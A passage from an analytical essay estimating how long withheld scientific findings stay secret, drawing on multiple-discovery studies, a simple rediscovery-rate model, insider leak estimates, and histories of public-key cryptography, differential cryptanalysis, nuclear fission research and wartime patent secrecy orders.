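A better test would separate two groups of scientists for many years and count the discoveries both made. Wars and political rivalries have produced rough versions of this experiment. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, which split scientists into Allied and Central camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent from its pre-war level.

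Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger examined whether scientists in the two camps kept working on the same topics. They translated the titles of scientific papers into English and compared each one with the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to its closest German counterparts as to its closest American ones. During the war, papers from the two sides became steadily less similar. The divergence stopped after the war, but the two sides didn't fully converge again, and relations between them remained cold.

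If most discoveries were inevitable, scientists on both sides should have continued along roughly the same path. The drift is some evidence against inevitability, but it is not strong. Similar titles show that scientists shared a topic, and two teams can study one topic for years without making the same discovery. Governments also redirected research during the war, and the two sides had different needs. Four years is also too short to reveal much about a rate of 2 or 3 per cent a year, because about 90 per cent of findings would still not have been found again by the end.

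The Cold War lasted much longer. Clancy draws on Borjas and Doran, who studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed. Andrei Kolmogorov had worked on probability in Moscow since the 1930s and built a school there. One of his students, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert in the 1950s and founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these subfields than the size of their profession would suggest. Borjas and Doran also quote a 1990 newspaper interview with Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard. He had failed for 20 years to solve one problem, and had asked everyone in America who might know how. Then he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

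These examples show that an advance can go unmatched for decades in a large and capable community. They don't show how often that happens, because people remember the surprising cases. If Soviet mathematicians had made discoveries at a steady pace for 45 years in complete isolation, and Americans had independently found 2.5 per cent of the outstanding ones each year, Americans would have lacked about 60 per cent of them at the end. Nobody has counted how many they actually lacked. Once the isolation ended, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often, but the number of papers they published and the citations to those papers changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important Soviet ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or that Americans may have found them independently. He proposes checking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and counting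 how many had an American equivalent.

Even a complete separation between Soviet and American mathematicians would differ from keeping a single finding secret. A government that withholds one finding leaves its rivals free to read everything else, including the work that led up to it. American mathematicians cut off from Moscow lost access to Soviet results and to the questions, methods and teachers that had produced them. They should therefore have taken longer to reach a given Soviet result than if only that result had been secret. Leaks across the border have the opposite effect, because they make the two sides' work look more alike than it would have if done independently. Because we don't know the size of either effect, we can't derive a rate from the Soviet experience.

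### Discoveries said to be ahead of their time

People who doubt that discoveries are inevitable often cite Albert Einstein. His 1905 theory of special relativity is a weak example, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. Kelly quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson, who thinks someone else would have found it, but at least ten years later. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a better example. One estimate, which seems to rest on hearsay, is that without him nobody would have found it until the 1970s. The argument is that a simpler theory, without curved space and time, could have explained most of the observations that Newton's theory could not, so physicists might have settled for it.

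Hilbert was working on the final equations of general relativity in 1915, at the same time as Einstein, but he did not discover the whole theory independently. Einstein had published the physical idea behind it in 1907, and in 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had proposed that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Hilbert's work suggests that someone else would soon have found the equations if Einstein had kept them secret in 1915, but it is not evidence of how long physicists would have needed if he had kept the 1907 idea to himself.

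For most claims of this kind, historians can only guess what other scientists would have done if the discovery had not been published. A long wait before the discovery is somewhat better evidence that it would not have been found again soon. Frank Morley found in 1899 that the lines dividing a triangle's angles into three equal parts always meet to form a smaller, equilateral triangle. Geometers had missed this for two thousand years, although it needs no concepts that ancient mathematicians lacked. If Morley had kept his theorem secret, it might have been a long time before anyone else found it.

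But a long wait can also mean that few people wanted the result. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in 1837, about a century before Alan Turing worked out the theory of such machines, but nobody built it. For most of that century few people had both a use for a computer and the means to make one, so the gap doesn't show that a useful invention would have stayed secret for as long. Clancy thinks that the ideas most easily lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. A government or company that withholds a finding has usually recognized that it matters, and its rivals may have done so too.

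### Why the lists and the censuses disagree

The distributions fitted to Merton's collection imply that between 28 and 54 per cent of discoveries are multiples, while the censuses seldom find more than about 5 per cent. Much of the difference arises because the lists include pairs of discoveries made ten or more years apart, while most of the censuses count only work that overlapped. If a third of all discoveries are multiples, and 20 to 36 per cent of those have a second discoverer within about a year, as the gaps on the two lists suggest, then only 7 to 12 per cent of all discoveries are made again that soon.

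Fame explains much of the remaining difference between the lists and the censuses. The lists consist of famous discoveries, which attract more rivals than the ordinary work that makes up most of a census. In the Protein Data Bank, high-profile projects were nearly three times as likely to be scooped as the average project. Dividing 7 to 12 per cent by three gives roughly 2 to 4 per cent, about what Clancy takes from the academic censuses. The close match is partly luck, since the factor of three comes from a single field, but we don't need to assume that either the lists or the censuses are badly wrong.

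The count of simultaneous discoveries also depends on how a duplicate is defined. Ogburn and Thomas treated several different telegraphs as one invention, while a patent interference requires two parties to claim substantially the same thing. A loose definition can be reasonable when the question is about secrecy. Hill and Stein counted two proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50 per cent similar, because biologists can use one such structure to work out the other. A rival with a closely related structure would therefore have much of what a secret holder was trying to protect. For most patents and papers, nobody has checked how close a substitute has to be before the original loses its value, so counts based on strict definitions probably make secrets look safer than they are.

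Abandoned work distorts the lists and most of the censuses in the same direction. Researchers who drop a project when a rival publishes are usually missing from both, but many would have finished if the rival had kept the result secret. The Protein Data Bank is a partial exception, because it still releases the structure of a team that gives up after depositing it. Of the projects scooped at that stage, 85 per cent still led to a published paper. Teams probably give up more often before the deposit, when they have less to lose by stopping, and the archive has no record of those projects.

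Publication also delays the rivals who continue working. Teams that lost a race before depositing their structure took 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams that lost after depositing, partly because they added more structures and analysis to distinguish their papers from the winner's. If the winner had not published, they would have had no reason to add this work, and their results would probably have come out sooner. The rates in the censuses are therefore better read as a minimum for the first few years that a finding is kept secret.

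## The view that the rate depends on how many people are searching

A solution that one team hides will probably not stay secret for long if a hundred teams are working on the problem, but it may stay secret for decades if nobody else is. On this view discoveries have no single base rate, and the lists and the censuses disagree partly because they cover problems with different numbers of people working on them.

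Merton thought discoveries were inevitable in principle, but his 1963 paper contains the main reason for doubting that they arrive on a fixed timetable. He was criticizing funders who wanted to stop scientists from duplicating each other's work, and he pointed out that nobody knows how many scientists, of what competence, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders pay for only one project on a problem, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He accepted that duplication might be wasteful for routine problems, which any scientist who works on them seriously can solve.

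### Searchers multiplied by their chances

A *searcher* is a person, team or AI system able to make the discovery and working on the problem. If n searchers work independently and each has a chance h of succeeding in a given year, the rediscovery rate is roughly

r = n × h

If each of n searchers has a chance h of succeeding within the year, the exact chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − h)^n. For ten searchers at 1 per cent each, that is 9.6 per cent, so the approximation of 10 per cent is good enough. If the searchers differ in ability, r is the sum of their separate chances, and one strong team can add more to it than a dozen weak ones. The person hiding the finding isn't included in n.

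The half-life of the secret is then 0.693/(n × h), so twice as many searchers means half the half-life. The model also answers Merton's question for anyone who knows h. The number of searchers needed for a probability P of success within T years is

n = −ln(1 − P) / (h × T)

If h is 1 per cent, 23 searchers have a 90 per cent chance of finding a solution within ten years. Five searchers have a 39 per cent chance, and a single searcher has just under 10 per cent.

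Measuring h is hard because failed attempts seldom leave a record. The time a problem stood open gives a rough estimate. Suppose 20 people worked on a theorem for 25 years before one of them proved it. That is one success in 500 person-years, so h is about 0.2 per cent. If the successful mathematician hid the proof and the other 19 carried on, r would be 0.038 and the half-life about 18 years. An estimate based on one success could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

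Searchers are also less independent than the formula assumes. People with the same training tend to try the same methods and fail for the same reasons, so doubling their number may fall well short of doubling the chance of success. A new tool can also raise h for everyone at once, as Vaughan Jones's work did for the four groups that announced the same knot invariant within days of each other.

### Findings worth hiding tend to have more rivals

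The best evidence that important problems attract more searchers comes from structural biology. Hill and Stein, whose census put the chance of getting scooped at 2.9 per cent, also estimated the value of finding each protein structure. According to Clancy, they predicted how many citations a paper on the structure would receive, using only facts that biologists could have known beforehand, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams. The busiest cluster of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

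If every team had the same chance of success, 50 times as many teams would mean 50 times the rate. The real difference is probably much smaller, because the figure of 50 comes from the most crowded cluster and one team can submit several structures. High-profile projects had only about three times the average risk of getting scooped. But their 8.1 per cent risk covers only the few months between deposit and release. If that period is four months and the risk is constant, the rate is about 25 per cent a year and the half-life is less than three years.

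Clancy also cites weaker evidence. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey, scientists whose work received more citations were more likely to say that someone had anticipated them, even after allowing for how many papers they had written. Patent examiners cite valuable patents more often when they reject later applications for lack of novelty. But valuable patents presumably attract more imitators, so these rejections may reflect copying as much as reinvention.

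To illustrate how competition affects a secret, Clancy assumes, without measuring it, that an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being scooped each year, instead of 2 to 3 per cent. After twenty years, only 12 per cent of such ideas would still be unfound, compared with more than half of ordinary ones. He concludes that other people would have supplied most of the important ideas in science and technology if their discoverers had not, but that many of the details would be missing. Important problems can also be very hard, however. Some famous conjectures went unproved for generations, although many mathematicians tried to prove them, because h was tiny.

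Governments and companies mostly hide findings they consider important, so a rate of simultaneous discovery taken from the average paper will be too low if their rivals could see the importance in advance. A finding whose importance became clear only afterwards, such as an accidental discovery, can be extremely valuable even though almost no one is searching for it. To judge how long a finding will stay secret, its holder needs to know how many people wanted it before it was discovered, which may have little to do with its current value.

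### Four assumptions behind the cap

The claim that rediscovery caps the delay assumes that other people go on searching as before, that whoever finds the result next publishes or misuses it, that knowing the result is enough to use it, and that nobody learns there is something to find. Each assumption is sometimes false, and some of the exceptions lengthen the delay while others shorten it.

Besides keeping a result secret, a government can classify the surrounding field, cut grants or hire the people most likely to make the same discovery. Each of these reduces n, so the secret can last longer than the rediscovery time the holder would have estimated beforehand. Withholding earlier results also deprives outsiders of useful tools, which lowers h. The holder therefore has partial control over the cap, although quietly stopping other people's research is much harder than locking up a document.

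The next finder may also keep the result secret. If a share w of rediscoverers do so, the finding becomes public at a rate of r × (1 − w). With r at 0.10, the secret's half-life is about 14 years if half of rediscoverers keep it secret, instead of 7 if none do.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) take up this point for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written after a dispute over OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the release of its language model GPT-2. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing a risky result does no harm because another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument when deciding whether to publish, and ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true only because they all acted on it.

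This is good advice for a scientific community setting rules for itself, but it is less useful to a forecaster. If a laboratory withholds a result that its competitors will publish next month, the result stays secret for only a month, whatever rule the laboratory would like them to follow. People who intend to misuse the result are also unlikely to follow the rule.

How much a rediscovery matters also depends on who makes it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe fields ranging from those where all the expertise belongs to people who would not misuse it to those where potential attackers are among the world's best researchers. Suppose ten outside teams are searching, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of making the discovery. Two work for an adversary, and the other eight would keep the finding secret. The adversary's own rate is 0.02, which gives a half-life of 35 years, while the rate for all ten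 teams gives 7 years. If attackers share what they know, however, one discovery can be enough for all of them.

Many people could use a finding that they could never have made. Shevlane and Dafoe place these people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where publication helps most. Secrecy can hold them back well past the first rediscovery, because they have to wait for someone who has the finding to release it. Secrecy does not delay people who could not use the finding even if they read it. Who falls in the zone also depends on what the holder withholds. In AI research, a strong scientific insight is most useful to experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, program code is most useful to less skilled users, and a trained model is most useful to people who cannot afford to train one.

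A capable rival may need years of engineering after learning the result, but those years don't add to the delay caused by secrecy, because the rival would have needed them after publication too. Suppose a rival would take eight years to rediscover a process and five years to build a factory for it. If the holder publishes, the factory is ready in year five. If the holder keeps the process secret, the factory is ready in year thirteen, so secrecy delays it by eight years. But if the rival can build most of the factory while still searching, the factory will be ready in year eight, and the slow engineering shortens the delay caused by secrecy to three years.

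Keeping a result secret also delays the people who would use it to defend against misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of 1960s research on uranium enrichment. Publishing it would have increased the ability of India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities, but a centrifuge blueprint would not have helped anyone build a better bunker. Delay harms defenders little in that case, but much more when the hidden result would have led to a vaccine or another remedy.

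The remaining assumption is that outsiders don't know there is anything to find. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls the risk from specific information, such as a weapon's blueprint, a data hazard, and the risk from a general idea an idea hazard. A general idea can be a risk because a well-prepared developer may be able to work out the details alone. Sometimes just demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to succeed. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm and doesn't know which are worth pursuing, so drawing attention to a powerful one saves a long search, even if everything about it is already public.

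In the model, news of a success can raise n, because people who had thought the finding impossible may start looking and people who were about to give up may carry on. The news alone doesn't make the finding easier to reach, but if it also shows roughly how the discoverers succeeded, h rises too. Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and a team needs a year to try each. On average, the team will succeed after five and a half years. If the announcement rules out eight of the methods that fail, the average falls to a year and a half.

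Outsiders can sometimes learn that a secret exists from the effort to keep it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices clumsy concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. His example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which he considers rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The comparison is imperfect because people who hear about a book ban know exactly what to look for. A laboratory that stops publishing gives a vaguer clue, and only to people who follow its work. Still, physicists abroad could notice when papers on nuclear fission disappeared from the journals during the Second World War. Bostrom gives reasons to expect these effects but does not estimate their size.

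### Leaks and the number of insiders

Reducing the number of outside searchers helps only if the people who know the secret keep it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how often insiders give secrets away. His aim was to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. He assumed that a leak from any one insider ends the secret and that each of N insiders has the same chance p of leaking in a given year. The leak rate is then

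l = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Withholding of penicillin from men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
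| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Under the lowest estimate, a group that wants to keep the chance of exposure below 5 per cent can have at most 1,257 members for a ten-year secret and 251 for a fifty-year one. The result depends heavily on the estimate. For a secret shared by 5,000 people, the lowest estimate gives a leak rate of 0.02 a year and a half-life of 34 years, while the highest gives a rate of 0.71 and a half-life of about one year.

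In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that works only for a constant one. In his model, the chance that a secret had already come out could therefore fall as the insiders died, which nmrqip compared to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes agreed that this was a problem, and the journal's editor replied that the results for groups of constant size were unaffected. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes instead adds up the changing risk over time.

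Another commenter raised a problem that is harder to fix, which is that three cases cannot support a general value of p, particularly when one estimate is more than 50 times the other two. Grimes also counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as insiders, which makes p too low, but used only secrets that came out, which makes it too high. He thought the high headcounts more than offset the choice of cases. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) argues that we cannot know what share of secrets fail, because nobody can count the ones that people are still keeping. He adds that true leaks often fail to convince anyone. Such disbelief should protect a technical finding less than a political scandal, since a rival can test a formula without trusting the person who leaked it.

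The chance of a leak also changes with circumstances. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility". A conspiracy is defectible if its members would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. An official who would face punishment for talking under one administration might expect a reward under the next, so a change of government can raise p for every insider at once. Leaks may therefore come in bursts, and a secret's holder can make them less likely by changing what insiders stand to gain or lose.

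Grimes's figures are rough, but they can help a government decide whether to hire an outside searcher. Hiring one removes that person's h from the rediscovery rate and adds one more p to the leak rate. If h is 1 per cent a year, it is about 40 times the highest estimate of p, so hiring the searcher should make the secret last longer. The advantage shrinks if each new scientist needs a large support staff, or if the hiring reveals to other countries which field matters.

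Bostrom suggests that leaks may become more frequent as the holder's technological lead grows. A country might be able to keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's. If so, introducing a new generation every five years instead of every ten would cut its lead from about ten years to about five, and both countries would reach more destructive weapons sooner. He gives no data on leak rates.

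### Three ways of keeping the same secret

Suppose ten outside teams each have a 1 per cent chance a year of making a hidden discovery. The holder might only hide the result. It might also persuade or pay seven of the teams to work on something else. Or it might announce the result but hide the method, as an AI company does when it publishes a new model's test scores without releasing the model. In the table, the announcement triples the number of teams searching and doubles each team's chance. These numbers are invented. Only one row includes leaks, at a rate of 0.02 a year, Grimes's lowest estimate for 5,000 insiders.

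| | Hide the result only | Also discourage searchers | Announce the result, hide the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside searchers | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Chance for each, per year | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Rediscovery rate | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Half-life | 7 years | 23 years | 14 months |
| Half-life with leaks at 0.02 a year | 6 years | 14 years | 13 months |
| Still unfound after 5 years | 61% | 86% | 5% |
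| Still unfound after 20 years | 14% | 55% | under 0.01% |

Discouraging seven of the ten teams more than triples the half-life, so the holder can extend it beyond the 7 years that come from hiding the result alone. The announcement shortens that 7-year half-life by nearly six years. It would shorten it much less if everyone in the field already expected the result and was working towards it. If only two more teams joined and nobody's chances improved, the half-life would fall from 7 years to just under 6.

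Leaks matter most when there are few searchers. At a rate of 0.02 a year, leaks end 40 per cent of the secrets whose holder has discouraged rivals, but only 3 per cent of those whose holder has announced the result. With Grimes's highest estimate of the leak rate for 5,000 insiders, a secret's half-life is less than a year under all three policies, and getting rid of seven rival teams gains the holder about a month.

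Discouraging searchers can also backfire. If a government cuts funding for seven teams at home, and ten teams abroad notice and take up the problem, 13 teams are searching instead of 10. The half-life falls to just over 5 years, shorter than if the government had hidden the result and left the field alone.

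## Historical secrets: how long withheld findings took to be found again

The lists and the censuses cover discoveries that scientists published. To estimate from them how long a secret would last, a forecaster has to guess what rivals would have done if the discoverer had kept quiet. A few findings require less guesswork because a government, a company or a group of scientists withheld them, outsiders later reached them, and surviving documents date both events. The clearest cases come from cryptography, where university researchers publish the kinds of methods that intelligence agencies hide.

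### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies struggled to manage the huge quantities of keys they needed. James Ellis worked at the Communications-Electronics Security Group, the part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ that protected government communications. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone in the 1960s, himself included, thought it obvious that an eavesdropper could read whatever the recipient could, unless the recipient had some secret advantage. Nobody had a reason to look for a way to do without shared keys.

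Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unnamed author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared key, because the recipient took part in disguising the message. One night in bed Ellis asked himself whether the same idea could work for ordinary encryption, and within minutes he proved that it could in principle.

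His proof, in an internal report of January 1970, uses three enormous lookup tables that anyone may see. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table to get a number x, and sends x openly. The sender uses the second table to combine x with the message and sends back the result, z. The recipient looks up z and k in the third table to get the message. An eavesdropper sees x and z but not k, and cannot work back from x to k if the tables are large and random enough.

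Ellis considered his number theory weak and left others to find a practical version. Clifford Cocks described one on 20 November 1973. In his scheme, the recipient picks two large primes and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides the result by N and transmits the remainder. Reversing this is easy for someone who knows the two primes, but anyone else would first have to find them by factorising N.

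Malcolm Williamson described a different scheme on 21 January 1974, and later a simple way for two people to create a shared key. They publicly agree on a number x and a modulus q. One of them chooses a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, so both get x^(ab) mod q. Williamson wrote this up on 10 August 1976, but according to Ellis, Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

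Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested public-key cryptography in a June 1976 conference paper, and in November published the same key exchange as Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman issued their method, now called RSA, as a memo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 4 April 1977. Cocks's scheme is a special case of RSA in which the power is always N instead of being chosen by the recipient.

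Ellis's idea therefore stayed secret for about six years and five months, and Cocks's method for three years and four months. Williamson's key exchange stayed secret for only three months if we count from his report. He thought of it after his January 1974 scheme, so the true interval could be up to two years and ten months.

Nobody seems to think that the Americans had help from GCHQ. Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ disclosed that work only in 1997, and for the twenty years before then it was mainly hiding that it had been first. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the British had invented the idea in parallel. According to The Aperiodical, GCHQ has since released two of Ellis's papers from 1970, so the British dates do not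 depend on anyone's memory.

These three intervals are not independent. Cocks's method had been secret for two years and seven months when Diffie and Hellman told the whole field that such a method might exist, and it stayed secret for only ten months after that. Inside GCHQ, the same step from the idea to a working method had taken three years and ten months. The obvious explanation is that many more people could work on the problem once it was public, but this is a single comparison, so the difference could be luck. If Diffie and Hellman had also kept quiet, Cocks's method would probably have stayed secret longer.

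In October 1977 the open researchers Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented a scheme based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about choosing numbers that add up to a given total. Ellis admits that GCHQ had not anticipated it, but adds that such schemes turned out to be weak.

### Differential cryptanalysis

A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the US National Security Agency, and the American government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasoning behind its design. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained that reasoning in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team had known since 1974 about a way of breaking ciphers that nobody had published, and had built DES to resist it.

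The method, now called differential cryptanalysis, requires an attacker who can get chosen messages encrypted. DES scrambles each message in sixteen rounds, and in every round it mixes message bits with key bits and feeds them into small lookup tables called S-boxes. Without the key, a single message is almost impossible to follow through these rounds, so the attacker has two messages encrypted that differ in a known way. DES mixes both with the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference going into each S-box.

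Each S-box turns some input differences into particular output differences more often than expected by chance. In Coppersmith's example, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs with a certain difference produce the same output difference, out of 16 conceivable ones. The attacker can chain these tendencies together to predict a likely pattern of differences through the whole cipher. When the encrypted messages match the prediction, the attacker can start to deduce bits of the key.

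After discussions with the National Security Agency, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the method. The method worked against many ciphers, and revealing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. The secret criteria made the cipher stronger, but many outsiders suspected that the designers were hiding a trap door that would let somebody read the messages.

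Other researchers reached the method at the end of the 1980s. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to break a short version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their work that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES with eight rounds, but did not reveal how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 as part of an attack on a longer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir (1990) applied it to a whole family of ciphers in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, a report dated 19 July. The secret had lasted about fourteen years if we count to 1988, or sixteen if we count to publication. If the National Security Agency had the method before IBM did, it lasted longer.

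After more than a decade without a known rediscovery, at least three groups found differential cryptanalysis within about two years. In the preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir also thank Henry Gilbert and Matthew Kwan for discussions and mention that both had carried out related attacks. Some of these people may have learned from each other, but such a cluster would still be unlikely if rediscoveries came at a constant rate of one every fourteen years. Biham and Shamir say that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. IBM had strengthened DES against this method, so DES was one of the worst ciphers in which to look for it. FEAL was newer and weaker, which probably made the method much easier to discover.

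The rediscovery did little harm to people who used DES. Even the best attack Biham and Shamir had published by then needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. The rediscovery did hurt anyone who had been using the method against less carefully designed ciphers, but neither IBM nor the agency has published enough to show how much they lost.

### Nuclear fission

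In the spring of 1939, physicists tried to keep a finding secret from rivals who were only weeks behind. German and Austrian scientists had discovered a few months earlier that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would follow. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University estimated in March that each split released about two, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who feared a German bomb, persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

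Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had just published its finding that fission releases neutrons, though not how many. Szilard's friends cabled to ask whether the French would hold back further results. Joliot refused. On 7 April, about three weeks after the Columbia physicists had finished writing their own papers, his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Columbia then asked for its papers to be published. After *Nature* printed the French estimate on 22 April, physicists in Britain began official research into nuclear energy, and others in Germany alerted their government.

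Joliot refused for several reasons. He disliked secrecy in principle, and a news report had misled his group into thinking that Americans had already published the group's main result. He also expected others to publish if he didn't. Both Joliot and Fermi believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that theirs were the only two doing this kind of experiment. Like the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey, they greatly overestimated the competition. A single rival still ended the secret within weeks, because that rival was very good and had almost finished. The number of searchers is therefore of little use in predicting how long a secret will hold without some idea of how close each one is.

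Physicists kept more to themselves after the war began. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history, records that the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee in April 1940. In June, without government involvement, he began asking journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and within weeks American scientists had stopped publishing important results on fission.

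The unpublished findings Weart lists include the conclusion that a nuclear reactor would work if physicists could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. As Merton would have expected, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all reached this conclusion within about eight months, between June 1939 and February 1940, largely without reading about it in each other's journals.

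The search for a moderator turned out differently. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it was suitable. Fermi thought it absurd to hide the figure, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to. Later that year German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. Carbon's suitability stayed secret from Germany for the remaining five years of the war, even though German physicists knew they needed a moderator and had tested carbon. If the Americans had published, the Germans could have checked their result against Fermi's.

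When several people make the same discovery, any one of them can also reveal it unintentionally. In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that neutrons could also split. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper, though Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. The *Physical Review* of 15 June then carried a report by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, two physicists at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of that process but hadn't seen its connection with fission.

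### What the missing papers revealed

The Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. This was a major result, but the bookseller and blogger Ptak writes that their note in the *Physical Review* passed without comment. In 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses. He found none, and saw that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

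By one account, other Soviet physicists had drawn the same conclusion in 1940, when well-known names disappeared from the journals. The inference was not difficult. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because so little research was still open.

Flerov learned from the missing papers that a secret existed, but he learned no physics from them. Soviet spies had also been sending Stalin reports on British bomb research since 1941, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's letter sped up the Soviet programme. Badash et al. (1986), who studied reactions to the discovery of fission, call it common knowledge that an atomic bomb had come closer. The missing papers added evidence that serious people thought a bomb worth pursuing in the middle of a war.

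IBM's silence about DES attracted just as much suspicion, but it drew attention away from the withheld finding. People who suspected a trap door had no particular reason to look for a new method of attack. Missing publications help rivals most when they already have a good idea of what is being withheld.

### The hydrogen bomb

American physicists arrived at the basic design of the modern hydrogen bomb in early 1951 and first tested it on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union followed with a test on 22 November 1955, Britain on 8 November 1957, China on 17 June 1967 and France on 24 August 1968. These tests came about 3, 5, 15 and 16 years after the American one. Soviet physicists had reached the same basic design by early 1954, about three years after the Americans.

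All four countries knew the goal, because President Truman had announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop such a weapon. Historians and veterans still argue about how much else they knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American and British programmes, had passed the Soviet Union information about earlier American ideas. Some Western writers suspected that Soviet scientists also learned from the fallout of the 1952 test, but Soviet participants said they could not collect useful samples. British scientists had worked with the Americans during the war and later studied fallout from foreign tests. China had Soviet help with its wider nuclear programme until about 1960. Some French veterans say they learned from a British hint which of their ideas was right.

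None of the four is therefore a clean case of independent rediscovery. The longer intervals for China and France are also weak evidence of how hard the problem was, because neither country had a serious programme in the early 1950s. The differences would be much smaller if measured from the start of each country's own effort.

### Wartime patents

A larger set of secrets comes from the American patent office. In July 1940 Congress allowed it to order inventors to keep an application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts 11,182 such orders up to June 1945, covering inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. During the war about one in 25 applications received an order. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

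The mass cancellation is useful as an experiment because the length of secrecy depended largely on when the inventor applied. An inventor who applied in 1940 might have waited five years for the order to end, while one who applied in 1945 waited a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and measured how often later patents cited them, to see whether later inventors worked on something closely related.

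Among inventors and firms without contracts from the main wartime research agency, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable ones to receive any citation. Those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, probably because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. The earlier patents had apparently lost much of their influence because they were secret for longer. The difference between long and short secrecy appeared in patents filed three to four years after the secret one and later faded, which Gross interprets as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such pattern.

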